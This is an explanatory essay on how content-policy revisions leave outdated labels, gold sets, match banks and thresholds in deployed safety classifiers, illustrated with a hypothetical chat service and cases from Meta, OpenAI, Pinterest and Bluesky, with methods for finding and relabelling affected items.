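# Policy changes and outdated labels in deployed safety classifiers

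## From written policy to deployed classifier

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether content breaks a content policy, the written rules for what a service allows. Social platforms run safety classifiers on posts and images. Providers of AI models, who usually call their rules for users a usage policy, run them on users' messages and the models' answers. The long-established way to build a safety classifier is to have people read the policy and label thousands of items as violating or permitted, then train a model to reproduce those labels.

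When somebody revises the policy, the new text can go live in an afternoon, but the old labels stay in storage, the classifier trained on them keeps running, and the test items used to check it still have the old answers. Updating these is a separate job that starts with knowing which parts of the system still reflect the old policy, and there are more of them than one might expect.

### From text to action

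Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, described how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. The team started with a taxonomy that listed and defined the categories of violation. Violence, for instance, had subcategories for extremely graphic material, for threats and support for violence, and for neutral depictions in context, which were acceptable. Annotators then labelled content by following written instructions. In regular calibration sessions, the team reviewed borderline items and cases where outside annotators and internal auditors disagreed, and rewrote the instructions with more examples and sharper definitions. The instructions therefore came to include decisions on edge cases that the taxonomy may not mention. The model was trained on the resulting labels and predicts violations in eight categories.

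The policy text itself often exists in more than one version too. At Pinterest, staff translate the public community guidelines into detailed internal enforcement policies (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). Such documents can be long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,014 words of moderation policy at the social network Bluesky and 26,298 at Meta. Descriptions of the violation labels take up only 1,854 words of Meta's policy, and most of the rest is enforcement detail.

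A trained model outputs a score, which has no effect until someone sets a threshold above which the system acts. A separate system can choose the action. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate software that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. OpenAI leaves that decision to its customers. Its developer guide, *Moderation*, gives the example of a single frame from a war film, which the model flags with a violence score of about 0.86. The flag is correct under the category definition, which covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. The guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so a film site would have to decide for itself whether to block the frame.

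Bluesky publishes the code of its rule engine, so it is possible to see how the copies of its policy differ. Its Community Guidelines forbid sharing graphic violent content to shock or intimidate, but exempt violence in clearly fictional or artistic contexts. The short description of the "graphic-media" label that Majumdar and colleagues compiled from Bluesky's documents has no such exemption. To apply the label, Bluesky uses a commercial image classifier from the vendor Hive, which returns scores for 128 classes, each with Hive's own definition. Bluesky's engine adds the label when the score for "very bloody", "human corpse" or "hanging" passes a fixed threshold, and this rule has no exemption for fiction either. If a still from a horror film doesn't get the label, that is because of how Hive defined its classes.

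This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a warning label can reasonably cover more than a ban. But if Bluesky rewrote the fiction exemption, the edit would change the Guidelines without changing the label description, the vendor's definitions or the thresholds.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, uses "operationalisation" for the work of turning policy into practice, which includes annotation guidelines, annotator training, training data and thresholds. At least two more things belong on that list: gold sets and match banks. A gold set is a small set of items with carefully checked labels, which a company uses to test its reviewers and classifiers. A match bank is a store of items previously judged to violate policy, which software uses to remove copies automatically. Meta's systems do this kind of matching and can repeat a decision millions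 of times. An item added to a match bank under last year's policy will keep triggering removals under this year's unless someone takes it out.

The enforcement system can also change while the written policy stays the same. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announced a move to more advanced AI systems for enforcement and said that its Community Standards would not change as part of it. The date on a policy page is therefore poor evidence of what a classifier currently enforces.

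The discussion so far assumes a fixed-policy classifier, whose policy comes from its training labels and cannot be changed by editing text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the violating examples have in common, and must be retrained when the policy changes. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the policy text with each item it judges, so a developer can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. However, OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models need enough time and computing power that they are hard to run on all content. OpenAI's own systems use small, fast classifiers to select content for this slower assessment.

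### An invented chat service

A hypothetical chat service handles 1,000,000 messages a day. Its old policy forbids all graphic violence, and 10,000 messages a day break it. The new policy exempts fiction and news, which makes 3,000 of those 10,000 acceptable. The service trained its classifier on 40,000 labelled messages. Of these, 4,000 are labelled "violence violation", and 1,000 of those are fiction or news.

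Violence makes up 1% of the traffic in this example and 10% of the training set. This gap is realistic because violations are rare, so teams look for them when building training sets. When Markov and colleagues used their current model to help choose which messages to label, the share with a violence label rose from 0.48% under random sampling to 9.92%.

### When the correct label changes

Write x for a message, y_old(x) for its correct label under the old policy and y_new(x) for its correct label under the new one, with 1 for violating and 0 for permitted. A message with y_old(x) ≠ y_new(x) is a flipped item. The flipped share is the probability that a message drawn at random is one:

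d = P(y_old(x) ≠ y_new(x))

In the context of policy revisions, label drift is a change in the correct label of unchanged content. A stale label is a stored label that was right under the old policy but is wrong under the new one. The chat service has 1,000 stale labels in its training set.

The value of d depends heavily on where the random draw comes from.

| Population | Size | Flipped items | Flipped share d |
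|---|---|---|---|
| All daily messages | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| Daily messages that break the old policy | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| All training labels | 40,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Training labels for violence violations | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

All four figures measure the same revision. A manager who hears "0.3%" will probably conclude that the matter can wait, but 30% would be closer to the experience of a novelist whose scenes the service keeps blocking.

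*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptability as a relation between an item and the policy in force, so the correct label can change while the item stays the same. To build a benchmark for image classifiers, the researchers first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed real or fictional graphic violence and whether it had a news context. They then computed the label by applying a policy's rule to those facts. Of the 265 images in the evaluation set, 262 are blocked under some policies and passed under others. For the chat service, the rule changes from "graphic violence" to "graphic violence, and neither fiction nor news", while the facts about each message stay the same.

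Some companies keep both labels. Pinterest's framework ties every label to a fixed version of the policy, and when the policy changes, experts label the gold set again, so each item has an old and a new answer. But people also disagree when the policy hasn't changed. Two of the Bluesky researchers, working independently from the same guidelines, initially disagreed on 31 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts (3.1%), about ten times the chat service's flipped share across all traffic. Most of the differences between an old and a new set of labels could therefore be ordinary disagreement.

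### Other things that drift

Machine learning has terms for the ways data can change after a model is trained, but most of them describe problems other than a change in policy. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the standard distinctions with a reader who follows property news while looking for an apartment. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to this reader, but articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor arrives and the writing style changes, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the same articles remain relevant. If a crisis produces more articles about houses, the frequency of relevant items, p(y), changes. If the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, the relevance of the same article changes. The survey calls this change in p(y|x) real concept drift.

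A policy revision, like the reader's purchase of a house, changes the correct label for the same input. A new slang term for a weapon changes p(x) in the chat service's traffic, and a war that fills the chats with violent messages changes both p(x) and p(y), but neither changes the correct label for a message the service has already labelled. The policy revision also changes p(y), because the share of messages that count as violations falls from 1% to 0.7% even though users behave as before.

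The term "label drift" can mislead here. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses it for a change in p(y), and so does *From XAI to MLOps* (2024). An engineer who installs a "label drift" monitor will therefore most likely get a chart of how frequent each label is. If that chart uses the old classifier's own outputs, it will show no sign of the policy revision on the day it happens, because the messages and the model are still the same. Gama and colleagues point out that real concept drift is not visible in the inputs, and that methods for handling it typically rely on feedback about how well the model predicts. For the chat service, that feedback has to come from reviewers who apply the new policy, because reviewers still working from the old instructions would report no problem.

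Concept-drift researchers generally assume that change is unexpected, so much of their work is about detecting it. A policy revision has a date, an author and a text, so it can be detected without a statistical test. The open question is which items it affected. Pinterest separates policy changes from other problems in its monitoring. It tests its model on the newest gold-set items to catch changes in content, re-runs the same model on a frozen gold set to catch technical faults, and relabels when the policy changes.

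### Kinds of revision

Many edits to a policy don't change any labels. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Reddit, collected communities' rules every week or two and found that many of the changes were to punctuation or capitalization. For these edits, d is zero and the old labels remain valid. A few changes added new rules that would affect decisions.

When the meaning does change, the direction of the change matters most. A narrowing revision permits some messages that were forbidden and forbids nothing new, so y_new(x) ≤ y_old(x) for every message and labels flip only from violating to permitted. A widening revision flips labels only from permitted to violating. The chat service narrowed its policy, so all its stale labels are among the 4,000 violence violations and none are among the other 36,000. If it had widened the policy, the stale labels would be among the items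 that annotators had marked as harmless. Many real revisions loosen one rule and tighten another, and then d alone is not very informative because it counts flips in both directions together.

An added exception, like the one for fiction and news, is a narrowing revision that depends on context. Markov and colleagues noted that their taxonomy labels "I will kill you" as violence, although the sentence may be unobjectionable in a story. Applying such an exception often requires a fact that the old labels didn't record. The chat service's annotators had no reason to record whether a violent message was fiction, because it made no difference under the old policy.

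Splitting or merging categories can make labels out of date even when the verdicts stay the same. If the service divides "violence" into "threats" and "graphic depictions", every violating message remains violating, but its stored label doesn't identify which of the two new categories applies. If the service merges them again, the labels can be updated automatically. Taxonomies also gain new categories. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced additional kinds of harm and newly calibrated scores in the same release. After such an upgrade, a customer's existing threshold may flag different content even if the customer's own policy hasn't changed, and OpenAI warns that custom policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

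Last, a company can change what it does about violations without changing what counts as one. Suppose the chat service stops deleting graphic messages and puts a warning over them instead. No labels change, so d is zero, and only the final link in the chain needs editing. This causes a problem if the training data came from enforcement logs that recorded the action and not the judgment. In such a log, "deleted" used to mean "violating", but after the change the log records a violating message as left in place.

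## Why a classifier keeps enforcing an abandoned policy

After the chat service exempts fiction and news from its ban on graphic violence, the unchanged classifier keeps blocking the same kinds of message. Suppose it catches 90% of the messages that break the old policy, or 9,000 a day, and also blocks 1,000 harmless ones by mistake. Under the old policy, 90% of its blocks were correct. That share drops to 63% under the new policy, because 2,700 of the 9,000 messages are fiction or news that is now permitted.

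Several systems around a classifier can preserve the old rule or bring it back, even after the model is retrained on new labels.

### The classifier learned labels

Editing the policy has no effect on a fixed-policy classifier because the model "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI writes of its traditional classifiers. Training adjusts the model's parameters to match its scores to the labels as closely as possible. The score for a message x therefore estimates P(y_old(x) = 1 | x), the probability that an annotator applying the old policy would have marked x as violating.

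When a policy change flips an item's label, a verdict that was right under the old policy becomes wrong under the new one, and vice versa. The classifier's accuracy on flipped items under the new policy therefore equals its error rate on them under the old policy. A model that caught 90% of graphic fiction when the policy forbade it now gets 10% of it right, and a model that was more accurate under the old policy would now get even less right. Accuracy across all of the chat service's traffic falls only from 99.8% to 99.56%, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise.

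*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) measured a larger drop on 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Moderators had graded the posts for hostility between men and women on a four-level scale. To simulate a policy change, experts then wrote four exemptions, such as one for factual remarks about a single individual, and these changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned model's precision (the share of its verdicts that were right), averaged over the four levels, fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. However, the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers retrained this model on the revised labels before the second test. A general model given the policy in its prompt also lost about four points, from a much lower start, so part of the fine-tuned model's drop probably came from the new rules being harder to apply.

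### Reviewers rarely look at what the system blocks

A classifier could recover if reviewers corrected its mistakes, but reviewers can only correct the items they look at. Lending has the same problem, because a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. If its model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the bank gets no repayment data that would reveal the mistake. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) calls this one-sided feedback, lists spam detection as another example, and shows that a model may never correct itself even if it keeps receiving feedback. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes a repeating cycle of fitting a model, making predictions, and adding to the training data only the cases that got the favourable prediction.

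On platforms, an algorithm often decides which posts humans review, and the rest get no labels (Lykouris and Weng, 2024, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*). Labels can also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that sends some queries to human experts and gets each label only after the query has waited in their queue.

Suppose the chat service automatically blocks messages that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to reviewers. This was a sensible use of reviewers' time under the old policy. But annotators applying that policy confidently labeled gory battle scenes as violations, so most such scenes score above 0.9 and are blocked without review. Reviewers see only the milder scenes, where the classifier was unsure. If the service retrains the classifier on their answers, it will learn much more about mild fiction than about the scenes it blocks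 most confidently. To correct this, the service has to send reviewers a sample of the blocked messages too.

Two-stage systems like OpenAI's, in which small classifiers select content for a model that reads the policy, have a related problem. When a revision narrows the policy, the second model can clear messages that are now allowed, but when a revision widens it, that model can't catch newly forbidden messages that the classifiers don't pass on. OpenAI sets its small classifiers to select content generously, which should reduce this risk but not remove it.

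### Old verdicts come back as training data

Many services add recent decisions to their training data to keep up with new slang and topics. If the chat service logs each block as a "violating" label, the unrepaired classifier produces 2,700 stale labels a day. After 30 days the log holds 81,000 stale labels, compared with 1,000 in the original training set. These labels are dated after the revision, so deleting every label older than the new policy would remove none of them.

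Lu and colleagues describe a safeguard for their system, which decides new cases by comparing them with stored ones. Logged decisions enter the store only if human moderators, applying the current policy, agree with at least 95% of a sample. This check would miss the chat service's stale labels in a random sample of all messages, because agreement would be above 99%. It would catch them in a sample of blocked messages, where agreement would be about 63%.

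Human review doesn't stop a classifier from enforcing an abandoned policy if the reviewers are working from the wrong rules. *Öcalan's isolation*, a decision by the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, describes such a case at Facebook. In 2017, Facebook wrote internal guidance that allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of people on its list of dangerous individuals, partly because of international concern about Abdullah Öcalan, a jailed founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The company failed to transfer the guidance when it moved to a new review system in 2018. It discovered the mistake about three years later, only because a user appealed to the Board over a post about Öcalan's solitary confinement. The company said it couldn't determine how many posts it had removed in the meantime.

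The Board asked Meta to exclude any errors caused by the lost guidance from its classifiers' training data, and Meta declined. Its reply, *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*, explains that reviewers answer a series of guiding questions about each post, and that their answers help train the automated systems. Because the lost guidance was in supplementary material rather than in the questions, Meta concluded that no training data came directly from it.

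This argument is weak. Two reviewers who lacked the guidance judged that the Öcalan post violated policy, although the guidance clearly allowed it. If they recorded those judgments in their answers, then by Meta's description the wrong labels went into training. Human review was also slow to recover. Meta restored the post on 23 April 2021, but on 6 August it still expected to need up to two more weeks to fully restore the guidance.

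### The old gold set approves the old classifier

A team that suspects a problem will probably test the classifier on its gold set. Suppose the chat service's gold set has 500 items, and 30 of them are graphic fiction or news still labeled "violating" under the old policy. The current classifier matches 95% of the gold labels. A perfect classifier for the new policy would match all but those 30 and score 94%. If the service releases only models that beat the current one, it will reject the perfect classifier.

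Agreement among reviewers can be just as misleading. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues measure separately how often reviewers agree with each other and how often they match the experts' labels. High agreement with low correctness points to a shared misunderstanding of the policy. Reviewers who all follow last year's instructions would produce this pattern, but without up-to-date expert labels the team would see only the high agreement. Pinterest therefore scores its reviewers and models only against the new labels once a policy changes.

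Public test sets also become outdated. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on a moderation dataset it had released in 2022, and had to adapt one of its internal policies to account for later changes. It could do this because gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy as text. A fixed-policy classifier trained on current labels would lose points on the same dataset wherever the rules have changed since 2022.

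### Stored verdicts outlive the model

Retraining a classifier, even correctly, does not change verdicts that the service has stored elsewhere. If the chat service caches verdicts to avoid scoring the same text twice, a popular horror story may stay blocked until someone clears the cache. If its phone app runs a smaller model that engineers trained to copy the old classifier's outputs, the copy will keep applying the old boundary after the original is replaced. Match banks cause the same problem, and there is an unusually detailed public account of one of Meta's.

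In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that Meta removed the cartoon 16 months later, in January 2022, because it matched an entry in an image bank for criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the image by mistake, even though Meta's procedure for such banks requires two reviewers to agree. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal, this time under its rules on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

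Meta had removed the same cartoon from other users' posts. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of those appeals (98%) succeeded, but the image stayed in the bank, where it could trigger further removals. Meta had an alarm for this situation, and the removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team around the time the Colombian user's post came down. A month later, nobody had reviewed the image. Meta took it out of the bank only after the case reached the Board, and then reversed the remaining removals and the related penalties. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

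The case began with a wrong entry rather than a policy change, since the cartoon didn't violate any of Meta's policies. It is still good evidence of how errors persist, because matching software treats an entry that was always wrong the same way as one made wrong by a revision. In both situations someone has to update the bank after a successful appeal, and here that failed to happen 210 times. Errors from a revision could be even harder to notice, because a revision that makes thousands of entries out of date might bring only one or two appeals for each, rather than the spike produced by hundreds of appeals over one image.

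The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked items that attract many appeals and many successful ones, limit the time between flagging a banked item and removing it, and publish error rates for its banks under each policy. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to the first in part. It reported that teams for some established banks remove items with high appeal rates within 48 hours. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a group of matched items after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can check them again. On the second, Meta promised standards for every bank but no common time limit. It rejected the third, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people without more context.

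These measures mostly depend on users' complaints, and none is triggered by a policy change. Meta also keeps "ignore" banks of permitted items to stop its systems from removing them by mistake. If Meta forbade something it used to allow, an ignore bank could keep protecting the newly forbidden images from removal, and appeals would not expose the problem because the people who posted the images would have nothing to appeal.

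### Who notices the mistake

After a revision narrows a policy, the main error is over-blocking, and everyone whose message is wrongly blocked has a reason to complain. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports that in February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. With so many appeals in an ordinary month, a few thousand more after a revision would be easy to miss.

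The reasons users give for appealing could help find them. According to the same document, Meta had begun letting users give a reason for their appeal. Of those who appealed, 80% gave one, and a third of them chose "it was a joke". The chat service could offer "fiction" and "news" as reasons and count how many users choose each after the revision.

Appeals help only if they are decided under the new policy. In a case about a video from Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, Meta's systems removed the post and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review. If the classifier is outdated, an appeal decided this way repeats its mistake.

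After a revision that forbids more content, an outdated classifier's main error is missing violations, which leaves no author with a wrongly blocked post to complain about. In a private conversation with an AI model, the only person who sees a newly forbidden answer may be the one who asked for it. On a public network other people can report a post, but many violations go unreported. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) classed 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts as unsafe. Bluesky's service had flagged six posts, all of them automatically. Its human moderators, who usually see only posts that users report or software flags, hadn't labelled any. These numbers are small and the misses weren't caused by a policy revision, but newly forbidden posts would have to reach moderators in the same ways. A lack of complaints after such a revision is therefore very weak evidence that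 the classifier has caught up.

### How long old rules have lasted

There are few public cases of a platform enforcing a rule after dropping it, and the closest ones don't give a clean measurement. In January 2023, Meta removed the Azov Regiment, a Ukrainian military unit, from its list of dangerous organisations. The Oversight Board's *Azov Removal* concerns a December 2022 Instagram post calling for the return of Azov soldiers from Russian captivity. Meta's automated systems detected the post, and Meta took it down. Meta didn't restore it until the Board raised the user's appeal, after the regiment had left the list. Meta's *Azov Battalion* (2023) dates the Board's decision to 8 December 2023, so the post stayed down for at most about eleven months after the list changed.

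However, this may not be a case of a classifier enforcing an old list. The Board doesn't say when the post was removed. If the removal came before the change, Meta's failure was not revisiting an earlier decision. Meta also acknowledged that the post was permissible even under the old listing, because the policy allowed discussion of the human rights of listed groups' members. The Board criticised both how Meta updated its list and how it enforced exceptions.

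Changes to thresholds can also persist. In response to the war that began in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the scores at which its classifiers removed content from Israel and Gaza under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. When the Oversight Board ruled on two posts that December, about two months after the change, Meta still hadn't returned to the earlier levels, according to The Forward's *Meta inappropriately removed content related to Israel-Hamas war, oversight board concludes*. The war was still going on, so Meta may have kept the stricter settings deliberately, but users couldn't have learned about them from the written policies.

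Meta revised its hateful conduct policy on 7 January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill, while certain slurs and harmful stereotypes remained forbidden. A classifier trained on the earlier labels would probably have kept flagging some of the newly permitted insults. This should have been a better opportunity to measure the delay, but Meta does not appear to have published how many such posts it removed after the change, or for how long.

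The Board's rulings that April concerned two posts about transgender people that Meta had left online, so they don't answer this question. The Board assessed both posts under the old and new rules. PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reported that a majority found no violation under either version, but that a minority thought both posts had broken the old one. The members disagreed about whether the revision changed the correct decision, even though they could compare both versions.

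## Working out which labels a revision changes

Most revisions leave most labels unchanged, so comparing the old and new policy texts first can rule out most of the relabelling. Relabelling everything would find every outdated label, but the chat service would have to pay reviewers to reread 40,000 messages to find 1,000 mistakes.

### Which way the revision goes

Since a narrowing revision can change only "violating" labels, the chat service needs to check only its 4,000 violence labels. If the stored labels record only "violating" and not the category, reviewers have to check every message with that label. Reviewers should also judge each message against the whole policy before switching its label to "permitted", even if it turns out to be fiction. If annotators stopped at the first violation they found, a gory story labelled "violence" may also contain unrecorded harassment.

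After a revision widens what a policy prohibits, someone has to search the items labelled as permitted for ones that may need a new label. Lu and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Software can retrieve the stored posts closest in meaning to a batch of example posts, and a keyword search can find posts that mention the people or subjects the new rule covers. Moderators then check the results and correct the labels.

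These searches don't show how many flipped labels they missed. Suppose the chat service bans praise for real attackers, searches the 36,000 messages without a violence label, and finds 2,000 candidates, 400 of which turn out to have flipped labels. Reviewers then check 300 random messages from the remaining 34,000 and find no flips. By a common rule of thumb, zero hits in n random draws puts the true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, so the limit here is 1%. That still allows for up to 340 missed flips, nearly as many as the search found. Lowering the limit to 34 flips would take 3,000 random checks that also found none.

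It isn't always obvious from the text whether a revision narrows or widens a ban, mostly because of exceptions. If the chat service later limits its fiction exemption to published works, it widens the ban by shrinking an exception. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a set of tests for models that moderate posts with images and text, breaks policies into small rules and records how they combine, for instance when an exception overrides a ban. If a policy team breaks down both versions of a policy this way, it can classify each edit as narrowing or widening. A revision that contains both kinds needs both procedures.

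The gold set offers a check on this sorting. After a policy change, Tian and colleagues chart how many gold items moved from each old label to each new one, before anyone adjusts the reviewers or models. If a revision only narrows what the policy forbids, no items should move from permitted to violating. One or two might move because experts disagree, but a group of similar items probably means that the new wording forbids something its writers didn't mean to forbid.

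### Recording facts and computing the labels

The chat service's annotators recorded verdicts, so changing a verdict means rereading the message. Song and colleagues' image benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, avoids this by storing facts about each image and applying each policy's rule to them. To establish the facts, three AI models that can interpret images answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each of 8,973 images, and a majority vote settled each answer. The rule for a general social network, for example, blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. The rule for schools also blocks fictional violence and toy weapons.

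With this design, a new policy needs only a new rule, which a computer can apply to all the stored facts. If the chat service had recorded three facts about each message, it could have compared its two policies like this:

| Graphic violence | Fiction | News | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Permitted | Permitted |
| Yes | No | No | Violating | Violating |
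| Yes | Yes | No | Violating | Permitted |
| Yes | No | Yes | Violating | Permitted |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Violating | Permitted |

The revision changes the labels on messages with graphic violence that are fiction, news or both, and a database query would list those messages. No row in the table goes from permitted to violating, which confirms that the revision only narrows what counts as a violation.

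The computed labels depend on the facts being right. In PolicyShiftBench, the three models agreed unanimously on 97.5% of 475,569 answers. With 53 answers per image, that leaves an average of 1.3 disputed facts per image, and models that agree can also share a mistake. When people judged benchmark items without seeing the computed labels, their judgments matched those labels 88% of the time on one part of the benchmark and 90% on the other. Song and colleagues chose images near policy boundaries, so agreement on ordinary content would probably be higher.

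Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, applied a similar idea to text at LinkedIn. They split a policy into yes-or-no questions, had a language model answer each one, and combined the answers with fixed logic. Under their spam policy, a comment is spam if it promotes or sells illegal or regulated goods or services and falls under at least one of 17 themes, such as gambling or weapons. They illustrate a revision with a smaller policy that stops treating cryptocurrency as spam and starts treating pharmaceuticals as spam. If a company has stored the answers, it can use them to find the comments that were spam only because of cryptocurrency and relabel them as permitted. For pharmaceuticals, there are no stored answers, so a model or a person has to check every comment labelled as permitted. The English training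 set alone had 39,871 such comments.

To find out how well a model could answer new questions, Mullick and colleagues moved the eight rarest themes from the training data to the test set. They measured recall at 95% precision, which is the share of violations a model catches when its threshold is strict enough that 95% of its flags are correct. Ordinary classifiers averaged 11.4%, and the models that answered questions averaged 33.7%. With all themes in the training data, the averages were 41.4% and 48.2%, so the questions helped more with themes that the models hadn't seen in training.

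However, recall after the simulated revision ranged from 13% to 70%, depending on the underlying language model. One model caught only 21% of the comments about selling human body parts, and only a third of its flags for that theme were correct. The underlying models date from 2018 to 2020, so current ones would probably do much better. A team looking for stale labels can also use a looser threshold than a live classifier would, because reviewers will check the candidates before changing any labels.

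Another problem is that asking people about facts produces different labels from asking them about violations. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. For each rule, 20 people looked at each of 2,000 items and recorded whether three features were present. The researchers computed a verdict from each person's answers, counting the item as a violation if the person reported any of the features. Another 20 people saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. The computed verdicts contained more violations than the direct judgments in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on the computed verdicts also flagged too many items, and they lost about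 as much accuracy as they would from adding 20% to 40% label noise.

The participants were online crowd workers rather than trained moderators, so the gap could be smaller on a real platform. But if the chat service computes new labels for the 4,000 violence messages and keeps direct judgements for the other 36,000, some of the differences between the two groups will still come from the labelling method. The direction of this bias is hard to predict, because the experiment tested only features that count against an item, and fiction counts in a message's favour. The service could measure the bias by having reviewers judge a few hundred of the violence messages directly and comparing their verdicts with the computed labels.

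### Facts that nobody recorded

Stored facts and stored answers both fail when a revision depends on a fact that nobody recorded, as the chat service's revision does. The result then depends on how the software treats missing facts. The rules in PolicyShiftBench treat an unresolved fact as absent, so an image passes if the missing fact is graphic violence and stays blocked if it is news context. This default did no harm in the benchmark because no unresolved facts remained in its final data. For the chat service, the same default would treat every violent message as neither fiction nor news. All 4,000 labels would stay the same, and the revision would appear to have no effect.

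It is safer to mark the fact as unknown and list the messages whose verdicts depend on it. In the table above, fiction and news matter only when there is graphic violence, so the list again contains the 4,000 violence messages. Reviewers, or a model whose answers they check, can then fill in the two missing facts.

A recorded fact can also become outdated. If the old policy counted any eyewitness report as news and the new one counts only reports by journalists, a stored "yes" under "news" may now be wrong.

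Lu and colleagues planned to simulate a policy change, so they had their moderators record whether an exemption applied to each post and why. A company can't know next year's exemptions, but it could ask annotators to write a short reason for each verdict. A reason such as "graphic torture scene in a story" would already have shown that the text was fiction.

### Testing whether the new text is clear enough

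Before reviewers apply a new policy to thousands of items, the team should check whether its wording leads to consistent labels. If the team clarifies the wording after relabelling, some of the new labels will also be outdated.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a test that they call Binocular Labeling. They write a policy and have a language model rephrase it as thoroughly as possible without changing the meaning. An AI labelling system then labels the same items twice, once under the paraphrase and once under the original. People set aside the items on which the two labels match and review only the mismatches, deciding which label is more faithful to the original. They use what they learn to write a clearer draft and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall, and in this case it comes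 to:

F1 = 2 × (items flagged under both versions) / (items flagged under the original + items flagged under the paraphrase)

Two versions can score above 0.9 and still disagree on many messages. Suppose each version flags 3,000 of the chat service's 4,000 violence messages, and 2,760 of these are the same. F1 is 2 × 2,760 / 6,000 = 0.92, which passes, but the two versions disagree on 480 messages, almost half the number of labels that the revision should flip.

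F1 looks high in this example partly because most of the messages are violations under either wording. Tian and colleagues measure agreement between Pinterest's reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 3,520 of 4,000 or 0.88. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, because each version flags three quarters of the messages. Kappa is therefore 0.68, much lower than the F1 score of 0.92. Passing the F1 test shouldn't end the review, and Chakrabarti and colleagues had people settle the remaining disagreements.

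Binocular Labeling can also miss mistakes that the labelling system makes under both wordings. If the system doesn't recognise role-play as fiction, it will probably give role-play messages the same wrong label twice, and nobody will review them. Reviewers should therefore check a random sample of the matching labels too.

### Policies meant to leave room for judgement

Some policies are vague on purpose. A rule against "gratuitous" violence lets moderators weigh circumstances that its writers couldn't list in advance. Rewriting such a rule until two paraphrases produce the same labels may turn it into a different rule that is easier to apply. The chat service could get almost perfect agreement by defining fiction as any message the user has tagged as a story, but it would then keep blocking novelists who don't use the tag.

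Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that discretion is already rare in large-scale moderation. Companies mostly don't let frontline reviewers use it, and only small specialist teams have time to consider a case more broadly. This is a good argument for precise labelling instructions, even where the public policy stays open-ended. A training label usually has to be a yes or a no, so if the instructions are vague, each annotator will decide in their own way.

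However, precise wording doesn't work for everything. Chakrabarti and colleagues accept that highly subjective categories may never reach 0.9, and they left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. The chat service's exemptions are close to both kinds of criteria, because a message may count as fiction only if its author meant it as fiction, and a false report may not count as news.

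Discussion and clearer guidelines also leave some disagreements unresolved. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two researchers had 31 disagreements over random Bluesky posts. They settled 21 by discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, but needed a third person for the other 10. With the clearer guidelines, they still disagreed on 283 posts in the sets made up of moderated posts and posts close to them. Most of the disagreements were about rudeness, intolerance and threats.

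*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows two remedies for ambiguous rules from American law and reports promising early results for both. One is to rewrite the rule repeatedly, as agencies do with regulations. The other is to keep the rule and give the model principles for interpreting it, like those courts apply to statutes. The chat service could keep its broad fiction exemption and add a principle for reviewers to read it narrowly when a message threatens a real person. This would make the labels more consistent without requiring a complete definition of fiction.

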